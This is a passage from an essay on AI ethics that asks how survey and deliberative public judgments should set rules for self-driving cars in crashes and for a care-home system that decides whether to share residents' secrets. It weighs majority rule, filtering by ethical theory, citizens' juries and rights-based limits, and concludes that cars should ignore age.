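If it does not weaken, the deliberators have to examine the reasons people give for it. They could easily discard whatever they dislike by calling it prejudice, so they should publish the grounds for exclusion before seeing the results and report the figures with and without the excluded answers. Savulescu and colleagues would also correct survey answers that conflict with conduct. In their example, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90 percent do. This correction makes sense for a forecast, but in a judgment about what is right it could restore a prejudice that people had overcome when they answered.

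Harris's complaint that people give ill-informed answers, as if playing a computer game, is easier to address. A citizens' jury could hear from Mrs. Novak's nurses, other residents and a doctor, and then question them for a weekend. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu point out in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often miss the reasons behind people's votes. A jury can explain that it accepts telling the nurse only because she can visit that evening, and engineers can write that condition into the rule. But a few confident speakers can sway a small group, so organizers should run several juries and record each member's view privately before and after the discussion.

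Following a majority is most dangerous when other people bear the consequences. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70 percent elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly. Such a vote is better evidence of self-interest than of what is fair. In the care home, suppose 70 percent of the public want the system to tell the nurse a resident's secret, but only 35 percent of residents who understand their own risks do. An overall average would hide the residents' answer among those of people who will never live there. The researcher should report the two groups separately, and the residents' answer deserves more weight because the secret is theirs.

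Some disagreements will survive all of this. Savulescu and colleagues think that public preferences should count for more where reasonable theories conflict and for less where they converge. That helps only if the public leans one way. If it doesn't, the care home can avoid a single rule by asking each resident on arrival whom the system may tell about missed medicine, and when. This works because the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing. Self-driving cars, however, need one rule for everybody, because each owner's choice would put other people at risk. Legislators could adopt that rule for a fixed period and then review it. Paulo and colleagues expect that views may change as human drivers become the exception.

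### Four instructions from one result

In a small study that gave people an impartial rule to choose, 59 percent still wanted a self-driving car to spare a child over an elderly person. Suppose a large and representative survey confirmed that figure. What the engineers should do next depends on which authority they give to public judgments:

| Position | A 10-year-old or an 80-year-old | A 10-year-old or a 20-year-old | What could change the instruction |
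|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Spare the child | None, because the survey didn't ask | A new survey |
| Filter the judgments through ethical theories | Probably spare the child | Choose at random | New evidence of bias, or a different set of theories |
| Let informed citizens deliberate | Wait for their recommendation | Wait for their recommendation | Better arguments or new facts |
| Treat rights as limits | Ignore age | Ignore age | A change in the right or in how courts interpret it |

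Following the majority gives an answer quickly, but 41 percent of people would be subject to a rule they reject, and the answer covers only the cases in the survey. Filtering the judgments covers more cases, because a reason such as "the child has had less of a life" also applies to cases nobody asked about. But such reasons are open to dispute, even within Harris's own work. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* recounts that he proposed everyone should have the resources for a fair span of life, originally about 70 years, which could favor the child. He also argued that justice requires treating people's claims to a longer life equally, which favors neither.

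Deliberation may be the best way to weigh those two arguments, but it is slow, and a car already on the road needs some rule in the meantime. Treating rights as limits gives the clearest instruction and protects old people from a majority that values them less. But it would give the same instruction even if 95 percent of well-informed people of all ages, including the old, wanted children to come first. The strongest reason for the limit, protecting a minority from others, would then largely disappear.

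For now, the case for ignoring age is stronger. The theories conflict, the majority in favor of considering age is modest and changes with the answer options, cars can't reliably detect age, and the people who would be put at greater risk have not agreed to it. Engineers don't need to choose among the positions on gender, because nearly everyone prefers equal treatment when a survey offers that option, all three theories support it, and German law requires it.
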